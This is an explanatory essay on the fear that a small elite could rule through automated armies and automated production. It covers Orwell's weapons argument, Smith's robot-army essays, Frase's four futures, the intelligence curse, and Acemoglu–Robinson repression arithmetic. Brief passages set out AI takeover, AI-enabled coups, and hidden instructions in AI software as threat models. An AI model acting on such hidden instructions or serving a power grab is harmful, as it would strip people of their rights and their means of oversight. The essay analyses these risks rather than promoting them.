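# Elites and robot armies: the case for and against a future in which a few rule by automated force

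## What the scenario says and where it came from

Novelists, essayists and lately AI researchers have feared a future in which machines do most of the work and fighting, and a few people own or command the machines. The rest of the population would gain nothing by striking, because nobody would need their labour, or by revolting, because the forces guarding the few would never waver or change sides. The idea is older than the electronic computer. It came back in the 2010s, when armed drones and worries about automation were both in the news. Since 2025, some research on advanced AI has treated it as a danger that remains even if the machines do exactly what their owners want.

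In this outcome, which we call the split, armed automated forces protect a small elite, and the majority has neither economic nor military leverage. Armed automated forces are weapons, robots and surveillance systems that do the work of soldiers and police with few or no humans. Leverage is whatever ordinary people can withhold from their rulers, which in practice is labour, taxes, military service and obedience. The most dangerous kind for a ruler is refusal, when soldiers, police or officials decline to carry out an order or go over to the other side. Every government that sends troops against a crowd risks this.

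Rulers who face discontent can make concessions or repress. The cost of repression is what they give up by choosing force, including the soldiers' pay, the lost work of people in prison, and the risk that the army turns against them. A purely self-interested ruler concedes when repression would cost more than the concession. Automation would plainly lower the cost of repression, since robots are not paid and imprisoning people whose work the economy doesn't need would not reduce output. It could also lower the cost of concessions, because a much richer economy could feed and house everyone with a small part of its output. It is not obvious which cost would fall faster, and much of the disagreement about the scenario is about this question.

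Most governments rely on legitimacy as well as force. Legitimacy is the population's acceptance that a government has the right to rule, and people who accept this mostly obey even when no police are present. The franchise, meaning the right to vote and the groups that hold it, turns citizens' leverage into a lasting right to remove a government without a strike or a riot. This works only as long as the losers of an election hand over command of the police and the army.

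An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Much of what the press calls a drone is not autonomous. Noah Smith noted in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* that people controlled the drones of the time remotely, and in 2025 he found in *The future of war is the future of society* that humans were still piloting them. The difference matters because a pilot can refuse. Still, a regime can secure the loyalty of a few thousand hand-picked pilots more easily than that of half a million conscripts, so remote control already reduces the risk of refusal.

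### Five premises

The scenario is really five claims in a row:

1. Machines replace most human labour.
2. Machines replace soldiers and police.
3. A few people control both kinds of machine.
4. Those few choose to exclude the majority instead of sharing with it.
5. The arrangement lasts.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Suppose robots can control a city but cannot run its hospitals, mines and power stations without people. The elite then still needs workers and may treat them atrociously, but this is forced labour rather than exclusion, and the workers can at least work slowly, break things and run away. Or suppose the factories run themselves but the guards are human. The owners then have no use for workers, but they depend on the guards they hire, who have relatives among the people being kept out.

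Both kinds of machine could also exist without a few people controlling them. Armed drones might be cheap enough for insurgents to have them too, or an elected government might keep command of the police robots and tax the factories.

Whether the few would choose to exclude everyone else is a question of politics and character that no engineering result can settle. In his essay *Four Futures*, Peter Frase assumes full automation and still treats the choice between an equal society and a hierarchy as a separate question. People with complete control might support everyone else from conviction, from habit, or because it would cost them so little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) suggest that AI-driven growth could give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". People supported this way would be comfortable but have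 no leverage, so their comfort would depend on the goodwill of whoever inherited the machines.

The two works differ on whether such an arrangement could last. Frase calls a world of fortified enclaves an "unstable equilibrium", since the people inside can never be sure of holding off the people outside for good. MacAskill and Moorhouse list reasons to expect such a regime to last. Software could pick out dissenters from vast amounts of surveillance data, a single world government would have no rival state to overthrow it, and a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and go on replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty need not fade from one generation of officials to the next. The last reason is the most novel, but it addresses only the loyalty of the workforce. The rulers could still die, quarrel over the succession or go to war with one another.

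The split requires all five premises to hold, so it cannot be likelier than the least likely of them. For example, someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones on the list had come true, would put the whole at about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. The assumption about earlier premises matters because premises that can fail separately may still be connected. Owners who pay no wages have more to spend on weapons, and people who hold all the weapons have less reason to share. Anyone who judged each premise in isolation and multiplied the results would probably underestimate the danger.

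### Three things it resembles

The split requires machines that obey, unlike an AI takeover, in which the machines themselves end up in charge. The fear of an AI takeover concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover and "human takeover" separately, and they object to the common view that everything will go well once researchers have learned to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them. Such progress would make the machines less likely to seize power but could make them more useful to a person who wanted to. The two dangers can also occur together, for example if an elite built an army that it wrongly believed it commanded.

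An ordinary dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow him. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw this point from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2005), a study by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. If AI systems loyal to the dictator did the key jobs of the state, the check these supporters provide would disappear. So the record of past tyrannies, grim as it is, comes entirely from regimes that needed human help.

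Inequality is about the size of people's shares, while the split depends on whether people with small shares can do anything about it. The rich in a very unequal country still hire workers and guards and live under laws that a majority might change. A population living well on an allowance it couldn't defend would be much closer to the split, even though it would look fairly equal in the income statistics.

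### Who the few might be

Writers on the subject often say "the elite" without saying whom they mean, though the groups they could mean are in different positions. Smith has in mind rich private individuals with their own drones. Owners of capital stand to gain the factories, but states hold nearly all the serious weapons and seldom tolerate private armies, so the owners would have to capture a state or become stronger than one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier might manage the second by quickly building an automated force from nothing, if industry were growing fast enough.

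A head of state already has lawful command of the army and the police, which is the hardest thing for anyone else to get, but usually owns neither the AI models nor the plants that build the robots. Senior officers have custody of the weapons. They have launched many coups, but always with soldiers who followed them, and automation replaces those soldiers. The heads of AI companies command no troops, but if their software ran both the economy and the army, a hidden instruction in it might give them more power than a division of soldiers would. The few could even be a whole country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that almost all global power might end up with a single country, a single company or a single person. If it were a country, its ordinary citizens might be among those who benefit.

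The steps needed for the scenario to happen depend on which group the "elites" are. The premise about control requires someone to combine force with production, and each of these groups starts with only one of them. The groups are also rivals, and a president at odds with the owners of the AI companies might look for allies among the voters. The choice of safeguards also depends on which group is meant, because nationalising the AI companies would take a route to power away from their chief executives and give it to the head of state.

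### Forerunners

Novelists described parts of the scenario long before anyone combined them. In Jack London's *The Iron Heel* (1908), a socialist movement is about to win national elections in the United States when an oligarchy of corporations crushes it. The oligarchy has no robots, but the novel shows how weak the vote is against people who control armed force and are willing to use it. Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), which draws partly on his time at General Electric, covers the economic side of the scenario. Engineers and managers run an almost wholly mechanised society, and everyone else has lost both skill and purpose to the machines. In Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), robots put up cheap dormitories in about a week each, and the American government excludes the unemployed from society by keeping them there on minimal welfare. Brain also describes a project in Australia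 to build a better society with similar technology, which makes his book the clearest fictional case of the same machines leading to opposite results.

The best-known statement of the military half is George Orwell's newspaper column *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* on 19 October 1945. Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while ages in which it is cheap and simple give the common people a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because it was simple enough to produce almost anywhere, and that every advance since the rifle had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939,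 and only three in 1945. He thought the atomic bomb, which perhaps three or four countries could afford to make, might complete the process by taking from subject peoples and classes "all power to revolt", and that the world might settle into an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, and the atomic bomb was one. Britain and France both built it, but a weapon that destroys a whole city is of little use for policing, and by the mid-1960s both had lost most of their African colonies. The rule also fits small drones badly, because they are cheap, and by price alone they belong with the rifle and the hand grenade. The present-day argument therefore depends on two features that his essay does not discuss. The weapon works without a person to carry it, and it can pick out one rebel in a crowd.

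Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, argued that once robot armies cost less than infantry, the many would lose the power that the gun had given them. He connected this to an existing economic fear that the richest one per cent would someday no longer need everyone else, and wrote that "what's really scary is when they don't fear the 99% either". *Four Futures* (Frase, 2016) expanded Frase's earlier essay, which sorted the possible societies after work by abundance and equality and called the one with neither "exterminism". Brad Wardell, founder of the software company Stardock, brought a cruder version to a wider audience when he warned of a division between "the Gods and the Useless", as Mike Brown reported in *Brad Wardell*.

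AI researchers began studying the subject seriously around 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to two lines of work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study AI-enabled coups, which are illegitimate seizures of power in which AI systems provide the support that people used to provide. Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues study gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any single seizure of power.

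### What kind of claim it is

None of these writers has shown that the split will happen, and the more careful ones do not claim that it will. Frase describes his futures as ideal types, which humanity might move toward without ever fully reaching. The core of the scenario is the argument that if a few people can produce and fight without the rest, they lose their strongest selfish reasons for treating the rest well. That could be true even if no small group ever gains this ability. It could also matter less than it seems to, because people with an incentive to do something terrible do not always do it.

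No one can test the scenario directly so far, because there has never been an economy without workers or an army without soldiers. A believer can also answer any reassuring fact about the present by saying that the machines are not good enough yet. The argument's individual steps are easier to examine. Historians can study whether past rulers extended rights because they needed or feared the people who received them. Political scientists can count how often regimes fell when soldiers refused to shoot. Armies already have some experience of what machines can and cannot do among a hostile population.

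## The argument that robot armies would end the power of numbers

Orwell judged weapons by the cost of making them, but Smith's argument about robot armies depends more on the cost of training and paying the people who use them. He argues that for about six centuries this cost was low enough to give ordinary people a power over their rulers that they had seldom had before, and that robots could take that power away.

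### How cheap guns made numbers count

*Drones will cause an upheaval of society* opens in 1400, when the strongest fighter was, in Smith's telling, a mounted nobleman who had trained for war all his life. Then guns made it possible for a farmer with two weeks' training to shoot him off his horse. After that, rulers won wars by motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and the loyalty of a small warrior class mattered less. Tanks, bombers and artillery never fully reversed this. They can destroy infantry, but they are so expensive that even rich countries hesitate to fight for long against people with cheap rifles. Smith's examples are Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States spent far more than its opponents.

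Smith admits that the power of numbers often produced tyranny, as in the Soviet Union and Mao's China. But Stalin and Mao still had to persuade a great many people to serve them, and Smith thinks their regimes softened once enough people stopped believing. A tyranny enforced by robots wouldn't soften in this way, because a change in public opinion wouldn't change what the machines did. Smith's argument therefore doesn't assume that future rulers would be worse than past ones, only that one of the things that used to wear bad rulers down would be gone.

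Smith thinks the turning point comes when autonomous drone forces are "cheaper than infantry at any scale". They would have to be cheaper not only in open fields but also in buildings and jungles, where cheap infantry has hidden and held out against expensive armies. Smith imagines swarms of small armed drones flushing gunmen out of such places while robot blimps drop guided munitions on bunkers.

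A low price doesn't establish his conclusion by itself, because if drones cost less than soldiers, poor people can buy drones too. But robots would make a group's military strength roughly proportional to its budget, rather than to the number of people willing to fight for it, as with rifles. Suppose the richest tenth of a society receives half of all income. Everyone else outnumbers them nine to one, but the two sides have equal amounts to spend. If the rich tenth's share rose to 90 per cent, they could outspend everyone else nine to one.

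Smith's argument therefore depends on inequality as well as cheap robots. He thinks robot armies would also block redistribution, the usual remedy for inequality, because rich people with private armies could refuse to pay taxes. The poor could not go back to living off the land either, because robots would be guarding the farms and mines.

He is less certain about the past than his tone suggests. He writes that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship might have freed Europe's peasants, and he offers the gun as one more candidate. The historical link between guns and votes is open to dispute, and his forecast is weaker if that link is weak.

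### Why soldiers get more expensive

Smith returned to the subject in November 2025, in *The future of war is the future of society*. He expected robots to become cheaper than soldiers sooner or later, because machines are generally cheaper than people and people keep getting more expensive. He explained in a footnote that the cost of a soldier rises with what that person could have earned over a lifetime and with the value society places on a human life, both of which rise as economies grow. By this reasoning, robots would become cheaper than soldiers even if their own price stopped falling.

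The footnote applies well to a rich country with plenty of jobs but rather badly to the split. If machines had taken most of the work, people's expected earnings would fall, and so would the pay needed to recruit them. An elite that also cared little about other people's lives could hire guards for almost nothing. Its reason for preferring robots would then be that they obey, and Smith's comparison of prices would no longer settle the matter.

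Most of the 2025 essay is about wars between states. Smith thinks new weapons cause upheaval only after societies reorganise to use them, often after a long delay. Firearms and artillery were widely used by the 1400s, but armies of hundreds of thousands came only in the 1600s, when states had learned to collect more tax and borrow more money. Countries that did not adapt were conquered by those that did. He expects drones and AI to force as large a change as gunpowder and industry did, and to make war more capital-intensive and knowledge-intensive. He tells Americans and Europeans to prepare for "dramatic, wrenching change".

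Smith's essay quotes the older one at length, up to the drones hunting gunmen, but leaves out the passage about the Robot Lords. He now warns that democracies may lose to better-organised rivals. He thinks China is adapting fastest, because it makes every part of a drone and because its control of the internet may hold the country together in wartime. He hopes democracies can find another way to hold together. He was still writing about war between states in May 2026, when he said in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (Smith, 2026) that drones are slowly replacing bombers and missiles for long-range strikes.

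Still, his earlier argument requires capital-intensive war, in which money buys strength directly. And if states copy whatever wins wars, a state that stopped looking after its citizens would be no weaker militarily once those citizens no longer helped it fight. Smith does not draw this conclusion in 2025. His other prediction, that war will depend more on knowledge, somewhat weakens it, because people who understand the machines could still withhold their help.

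### What rulers owed their soldiers

The historian Harold James reaches a similar conclusion from the history of voting rights. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, he argues that both world wars extended the vote to more people because governments had to reward soldiers and their families for their sacrifices. Liberals had long held that a state should not ask people to die for it unless they had some say in how it was run. Now that technology does more of the fighting, James writes, power is moving away from the people again.

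Smith attributes citizens' power to their ability to fight their rulers, while James attributes it to their having fought on their rulers' behalf. On Smith's account, ordinary people therefore keep their leverage until machines can defeat them, but on James's they start to lose it as soon as the state stops asking them to serve, which can happen without any robots. James's example is Russia's war in Ukraine, for which Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from the outlying regions, and has spared the populations of Moscow and St Petersburg.

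James also recalls the medieval division of society into those who prayed, those who fought and those who worked. The aristocracy claimed power because it fought, and people stopped accepting its right to rule after it gave up fighting for a life at court. James uses the story to show that political power follows military service, but it should also worry anyone who hopes to rule through robots. The owners of a robot army would not be fighting either, so they could not claim to have earned power by risking their lives, and would have to find another source of legitimacy or rule without one.

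*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that large numbers of people would still decide a war for survival between technologically equal powers, because each side would escalate in response to the other until nothing else could settle it. If that is right, a state would still need its citizens in the worst case, and would have some reason to keep them loyal, but only if it had an equal rival.

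### Belief, taxes and obedience

A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, starts from the same history as Smith but addresses a problem he passes over. Weapons have grown more expensive for more than a century, which by Orwell's rule should have brought aristocracy back. The post gives two reasons why it hasn't. Local fighters can still make an occupation not worthwhile for the occupier. And the weapons of the great powers now cost so much that only a government its people believe in can pay for enough of them. So even a state that did not fear its people would have needed their belief, because belief makes them willing to pay high taxes and make large sacrifices.

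The post suggests that the power of numbers could end. A state with automated factories might produce weapons no matter how unpopular it was. Robot soldiers might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and surveillance might make it easier to find dissenters and kill them. Empires used to recruit their police from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, so that sympathy would not get in the way. Autonomous weapons would give any ruler enforcers that have no ties to the population and are hard to bribe.

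The conclusion is narrower than Smith's. Governments could ignore mass protests, but a lone hacker or saboteur might still disrupt a large system. Some leverage would then survive, but it would belong to a few skilled people instead of the crowd. One respondent to the post doubts even this, arguing that a very capable AI system would defend computer networks better than any individual could attack them.

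Another commenter disputes the starting point, arguing that freedom came when the best soldiers belonged to a class too large to be bought off one by one and educated enough to organise, as the heavy infantry of Athens did. Armies of untrained, interchangeable peasants, on this account, never produced it. If wars depend on skilled drone pilots, the next such class might be young engineers, and rulers would have to please a great many of them. If wars depend on the most advanced AI models, rulers would need perhaps a few hundred industry leaders and some thousands of engineers.

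This seems a better question than whether guns or robots are cheaper, because what matters is how many people it takes to produce effective force and how easily a ruler could replace them. In 2025 Smith himself observed that the supply of skilled pilots limited how many drones an army could use at once. While that lasts, rulers need the pilots, a new group. Full autonomy would remove them too, leaving rulers dependent on the people who build and maintain the machines.

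The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the domestic version of the argument in *Democracy and Robots*, a set of lecture slides from 2018. He argues that in the modern era labour became more expensive and capital accumulated, so seizing what people produced cost more and brought in less. Rulers therefore found it cheaper to let people govern themselves, both at home and in the colonies. He expects military automation to reverse most of this, because robots that can cheaply occupy a foreign country can also police their own. He makes an exception for knowledge work. Forcing people to have ideas is harder than forcing them to dig, so a government would still have to reward the people whose ideas it needed.

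### When force is cheaper than the vote

Gartzke's argument is about costs, which a well-known model can quantify. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why an elite would give the vote to people who will use it to tax the elite, and answer that it does so when the alternatives are worse.

In the simplest version, a rich elite rules a poorer majority. A war, a slump or a bad harvest gives the majority a brief chance to revolt. The elite can respond by promising to share some of its income, using force, or granting the vote. A promise may not be enough, because the elite stays in power and can break its word once the threat of revolt has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so the majority has more reason to trust it.

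These chances are brief. Acemoglu and Robinson note that many countries became democratic just after wars, when the citizens who made up the armed forces had not yet gone home, as in Germany after the First World War. A state that fought with robots instead would never give its citizens that opportunity.

Now suppose that nobody trusts the elite's promises, and that the vote would be enough to prevent a revolt. The elite has to compare what democracy would take from it with what force would cost. Let the elite be a share d of the population and receive a share s of all income. Democracy taxes everyone at the rate t and pays the money back in equal amounts to each person. Repression always works, but it destroys a fraction k of everyone's income. If we ignore the waste that taxation causes, the elite does better by using force when

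k < t(s − d)/s

An example with 100 people and 100 units of income shows where this comes from. The elite are ten people (d = 0.1) who receive half the income (s = 0.5), or 5 units each. At a tax rate of 30 per cent (t = 0.3), each of them pays 1.5 units. The tax raises 30 units in all, so everyone gets 0.3 back. Each member of the elite therefore loses 1.2 units, or 24 per cent of their income. Repression is the better choice for them if it costs less than that.

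If the society were far more unequal, with the same ten people receiving 90 of the 100 units, each would have 9, pay 2.7 in tax and get 0.3 back. Each would lose 2.4 units, or about 27 per cent of their income, so the most it would be worth paying for repression would rise by only three percentage points.

The elite grants the vote in both societies if repression costs 30 per cent of income, and uses force in both if it costs 5 per cent. In this example, cheaper force matters far more than greater inequality. At 5 per cent, the elite would do better under democracy only if the richest tenth received less than 12 per cent of all income, which is close to complete equality.

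This result depends partly on holding the tax rate at 30 per cent. In the full model the voters choose the rate, and they choose a higher one when the elite has more to take. They don't take everything, because high taxes discourage work and investment and so waste income. Suppose the share of national income lost to this waste is half the square of the tax rate, a simple rule that meets the book's conditions. The voters would then choose a rate of about 44 per cent in the first society and 89 per cent in the second, and repression would be worthwhile for the elite at any cost below about 38 per cent in the first and 83 per cent in the second. Under that rule inequality matters a great deal, and even repression costing 30 per cent would be worthwhile in both societies. So the finding that cheap force matters more than inequality holds for countries where something other than the voters' own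 interest keeps taxes down, such as a constitution or the ease of moving money abroad. The danger from very cheap force remains whether the tax rate is fixed or chosen by the voters, since repression costing 5 per cent is worthwhile in both cases.

Many of the countries where people worry about the split are already democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the same reasoning to coups in democracies, where an elite takes back power because democracy costs it too much. Voters can try to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes, but the elite may not trust them to keep the promise once the danger has passed. If cheap armed machines came into private hands, the first visible effect might therefore be that an elected government no longer dared to tax the machines' owners.

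### The value of machines that never refuse

The calculations so far assume that repression always works. In practice soldiers may refuse to carry it out, as in Romania in December 1989, when the army that Nicolae Ceausescu had sent against demonstrators joined them. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add a chance that repression fails and a revolution takes everything the elite has. The table applies their formula to the two societies above, with the tax rate back at 30 per cent, and shows the highest cost, as a share of income, at which repression still leaves the elite better off.

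| Chance that repression fails | Elite receives 50% of income | Elite receives 90% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 27% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% |
| 20% | 5% | 8% |
| 25% | never pays | 2% |

If the elite receives half the income and repression has a one-in-four chance of failing, the elite would not use force even if it were free. If machines removed that risk, the elite would be willing to give up almost a quarter of its income to avoid democracy. This suggests that reliable obedience could matter more to a ruler than a low price. An elite might choose robots that cost more than soldiers, so Smith's turning point could come before robots were cheaper than infantry.

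The same table shows the danger of an unreliable robot army to its owner. If opponents could hack the army, or if it misread its orders in a crisis, the owner would face a risk much like mutiny. Robots protect a ruler only if they are less likely to fail than people, and whether they are is an engineering question outside the scope of the model.

### When a revolt is no longer worth it

The elite faces this choice only if the majority would gain from a revolt. In the model, a revolt always succeeds unless the elite has used repression, but the fighting destroys part of the country's income, and the rebels share what is left. In the first society, the 90 poorer people have 50 units between them. They would gain from a revolt that destroyed 40 units, which would leave them 60, but lose from one that destroyed 60, which would leave them 40. Revolt is therefore not a threat when the share of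 income it would destroy exceeds s, the elite's share.

An elite in that position doesn't need to repress, share or grant the vote, because nobody has a reason to challenge it. Automation could put an elite in this position if the factories and power stations were easy to wreck, or if they couldn't run without their owners' consent. Such a country might look calm and even contented from outside.

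Extreme inequality makes this kind of safety harder to reach. If the elite receives 90 per cent of the income, everyone else lives on the remaining tenth, so a revolt is worthwhile for them unless it would destroy more than 90 per cent of what the country produces. An elite that excluded everyone else, as in the split, could not rely on the damage from a revolt to deter them and would need a force able to stop them.

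The vote might not satisfy the majority either. With the tax rate at 30 per cent, democracy would raise the majority's total income from 10 units to 34 in the very unequal society. They would still do better by revolting if the revolt destroyed less than 66 units. The elite would then use force whatever it cost, since granting the vote would not prevent a revolt. A democracy with limited power to tax is therefore least useful for preventing revolt where inequality is greatest.

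### What the model leaves out

Debs (2010) points out in *Economics of dictatorship* that the two leading economic theories of dictatorship, Acemoglu and Robinson's and Carles Boix's, reduce politics to a conflict between the rich and the poor. This makes the arithmetic possible, but it also treats the elite as one person. Acemoglu and Robinson relax this assumption in later chapters, where landowners quarrel with industrialists and hardliners with moderates.

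Divisions within the elite matter even more when the weapons are robots, because someone has to command them. A rich person who helps to abolish elections avoids a tax of known size but then lives under whoever controls the robots. If that commander might one day confiscate everything, the rich person faces the same kind of risk as that of a failed repression in the table. In the first society, anyone who put the chance of confiscation above 24 per cent would rather pay the tax and keep the vote. Some of the rich might therefore defend democracy out of self-interest.

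The basic version also leaves out norms, since its elite cares only about income. In an extension, Acemoglu and Robinson let people value democracy for its own sake. That extension omits repression, but the two are easy to combine. In the first society, democracy costs each member of the elite 1.2 units, and repression at 5 per cent costs 0.25. Members who valued living in a democracy at more than 0.95 units, or 19 per cent of their income, would still choose it. If repression were free, they would have to value democracy at more than 24 per cent. That is a lot to give up out of conviction alone, but many people already pay taxes at such rates without trying to overthrow the government. The calculation also gives every unit of income equal weight, which probably exaggerates how much a very rich elite would mind the tax.

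Acemoglu and Robinson say little about soldiers in the book. They treat the military as an instrument of one side or the other, and they list this among the main gaps in their theory because real armies often pursue interests of their own. The gap matters less for robot armies than for the history they were trying to explain, since a robot army is supposed to have no interests of its own.

The formulas also leave out foreign powers, which can make repression harder or easier. A neighbour might arm the rebels or lend the ruler its own drones. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that apartheid in South Africa became less profitable partly because of foreign sanctions, and partly because, as the economy developed, white South Africans depended more and more on the work of the Africans they were repressing. Robot soldiers could not have removed that dependence, because the mines and factories would still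 have needed workers.

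## The argument that owners would stop needing workers

The economic argument for the split is that owners, unlike apartheid's rulers, could do without the people they repressed. It starts with jobs and turns to weapons only at the end. Workers would lose their bargaining power, governments would then lose much of their reason to invest in them, and little more than law and habit would protect political rights.

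### From wages to rights

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a large company that can use an AI system to do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. The company probably stops hiring juniors first, because that causes less trouble than firing them, and makes layoffs later, when a recession or a bad quarter provides an excuse. Better systems then take over the work of managers and perhaps of executives. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that automate. Drago and Laine expect regulators, unions and sceptical investors to slow this down, and office work to be automated before most physical work, because robots are further behind.

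Earlier office technology did not have this effect. A laptop made an analyst more productive but couldn't do the analyst's job, so companies bought laptops and kept their analysts. When a machine can do the whole job equally well, few employers will pay a person much more than the machine costs. In the past, workers facing this limit on their wages moved to other work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may no longer be able to, because past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI might compete with people in nearly all mental work.

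Competition with AI systems, which don't need to eat, could then push wages below what a person needs to live on. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that this will happen before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125.

Wages need not fall steadily. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. While plenty of tasks still need people, cheap machines make those people more productive, and employers compete for them. Wages collapse when too few such tasks remain to occupy everyone. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines remain unable to do some tasks, and wages drop sharply but later recover. The long-run level of wages therefore depends largely on whether machines ever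 take over the last few tasks, and healthy wages today are weak evidence either way.

Falling wages would also weaken strikes, which work when the lost output costs an employer more than a concession would. Suppose a power company replaces 990 of its 1,000 workers with machines. The ten who remain could still black out the city, so the company has good reason to pay them well, but it has no such reason to pay the other 990. The argument therefore doesn't require complete automation, since most people could lose their leverage long before an economy runs without workers.

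The change would also affect what governments tax. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022 for the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest comes from taxes on what people earn and spend, so a government gains when its citizens are educated and employed. If machines earned most of the income, it would have to tax the companies that owned them, and better schools would bring in no extra revenue. Drago and Laine acknowledge that parents might still prefer human teachers, but argue that the people with the money would have no incentive to fund the schools. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the claim that states relying on oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens. Some of these states, such as Norway, have nonetheless benefited from their resources.

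The step from lost taxes to lost rights is the weakest in the argument. Drago and Laine say rulers care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can remove rulers by voting or revolting. An automated economy removes only the first reason. Voters could still elect a government that taxed the machines and paid for schools, even if the schools produced no revenue. The split would happen only if someone overpowered the voters or made their votes meaningless. Drago and Laine expect better surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless in autocracies, and they think a country probably needs to be a democracy already to have a chance of escaping.

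### What voters could take from the owners

A pessimistic argument about democracy suggests why owners might want to get rid of it. For most of the five thousand years since the first states appeared, nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, roughly since the Industrial Revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson have a theory of why. The old elites held their wealth in land, which a government can easily divide up and the owner can't take abroad. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that trained their workforce. And they had more to fear from refusing democracy, because cities brought crowds together, armies relied on conscripts, and unrest in one place could stop production in many others.

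Automation could reverse most of this. Schools for the poor would no longer make the rich richer, and refusing to work or fight would no longer hurt anyone in power. Meanwhile, voters might demand more. If much of the population lived on welfare and the rest on investments, nobody could easily claim to have earned a fortune by working harder, and taking part of that fortune would disrupt production less than it does now.

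The model in the previous section gives an idea of how much this last point could matter. In the society where the richest tenth received half of all income, voters chose a tax rate of about 44 per cent, because higher rates would have discouraged too much work and investment. A robot doesn't work less when the government taxes its owner, although the owner might buy fewer robots. If automation halved the waste from any given tax rate, the same voters would choose a rate of about 89 per cent. The elite would then gain from using force if it cost less than about 75 per cent of income, up from 38 per cent. So the rich could have more reason to oppose democracy even if their share of income didn't grow.

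Owners might also escape the tax. A data centre is as hard to move as a factory, but its owner can copy the software to another country in minutes, and owners who can leave have less reason to overthrow a government. The historical pattern is even less conclusive. Theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm, and the one behind this argument leaves out culture. Two centuries is also too short to show whether a trend will last. Witch-hunting in Europe rose and disappeared in about that time, while Christianity and Islam have lasted many times longer.

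### Four futures after work

In *Four Futures*, Frase assumes full automation, then asks whether energy and raw materials are plentiful and whether people share them as equals or live under a ruling class. He names an outcome for each combination of answers.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they need and work only if they like to | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge for goods that cost almost nothing to make |
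| **Scarcity** | Socialism: everyone gets a right to use a limited amount of energy and materials | Exterminism: a few live in plenty and exclude or kill the rest |

Frase explains rentism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object on request. In a rentist society, anyone who asked it for a cup of tea would have to pay the company that owned the pattern for tea. The law would keep goods scarce, and the owners would need customers with money, but customers would have few ways to earn it. Frase expects some work for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but notes that machines could do much of that too. Owners as a group might want the government to give people an income so that they could keep paying, but each owner would prefer the others to pay the tax.

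Rentism keeps the majority alive, but being customers gives them little protection. Suppose the government takes 100 units of money from the owners and gives it to the public, who spend it all on the owners' products. The owners get their money back but have given away the products. As a group, they would have been better off keeping the products or using the machines to make something else. Frase sees this problem and suggests two answers. An owner might hold the rights to apples and little else, and so need income to buy everything else. Or the owners might value their power over others for its own sake.

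Drago and Laine don't think the economy would need ordinary customers. Rich people could direct production towards settling Mars, states could direct it towards military power, and companies could sell land, energy and robots to one another. If Drago and Laine are right, people would be no safer as customers than as workers, and rentism would last only as long as the owners enjoyed having people beneath them.

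Exterminism requires both scarcity and hierarchy. A shortage among equals leads to rationing. If goods are abundant, the rich lose nothing by letting other people have enough, and may gain fees or status from it. The elite gains materially by shutting everyone else out only if the poor consume what the rich could otherwise have and the rich are in a position to decide. Frase described this, in an interview with Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, as a world where the elite would have to live less well for everyone else to live decently.

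Frase expects the scarcity to come from climate change and exhausted resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the AI economy itself could also cause it. Companies running AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as total output soared. A society could be thousands of times richer than today's and still face scarcity in Frase's sense, if every field that could feed a village was worth more as the site of a data centre. This would complicate the common reply that supporting everyone would be cheap.

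Frase does not rank his futures by likelihood, and according to a review of his book by Szetela, he expects a mixture of all four. In another interview, the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he said that political struggle would settle whether automation brought unemployment or free time, as it had once won the eight-hour day. But the workers who won the eight-hour day could threaten to strike, and a strike would have no effect in his exterminist future because owners would no longer need workers.

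### How institutions could fail together

In Kulveit and colleagues' version of the argument, nobody has to plan the outcome. They begin by distinguishing two ways people influence large institutions. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them, and so have to keep enough of them alive, trained and willing to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

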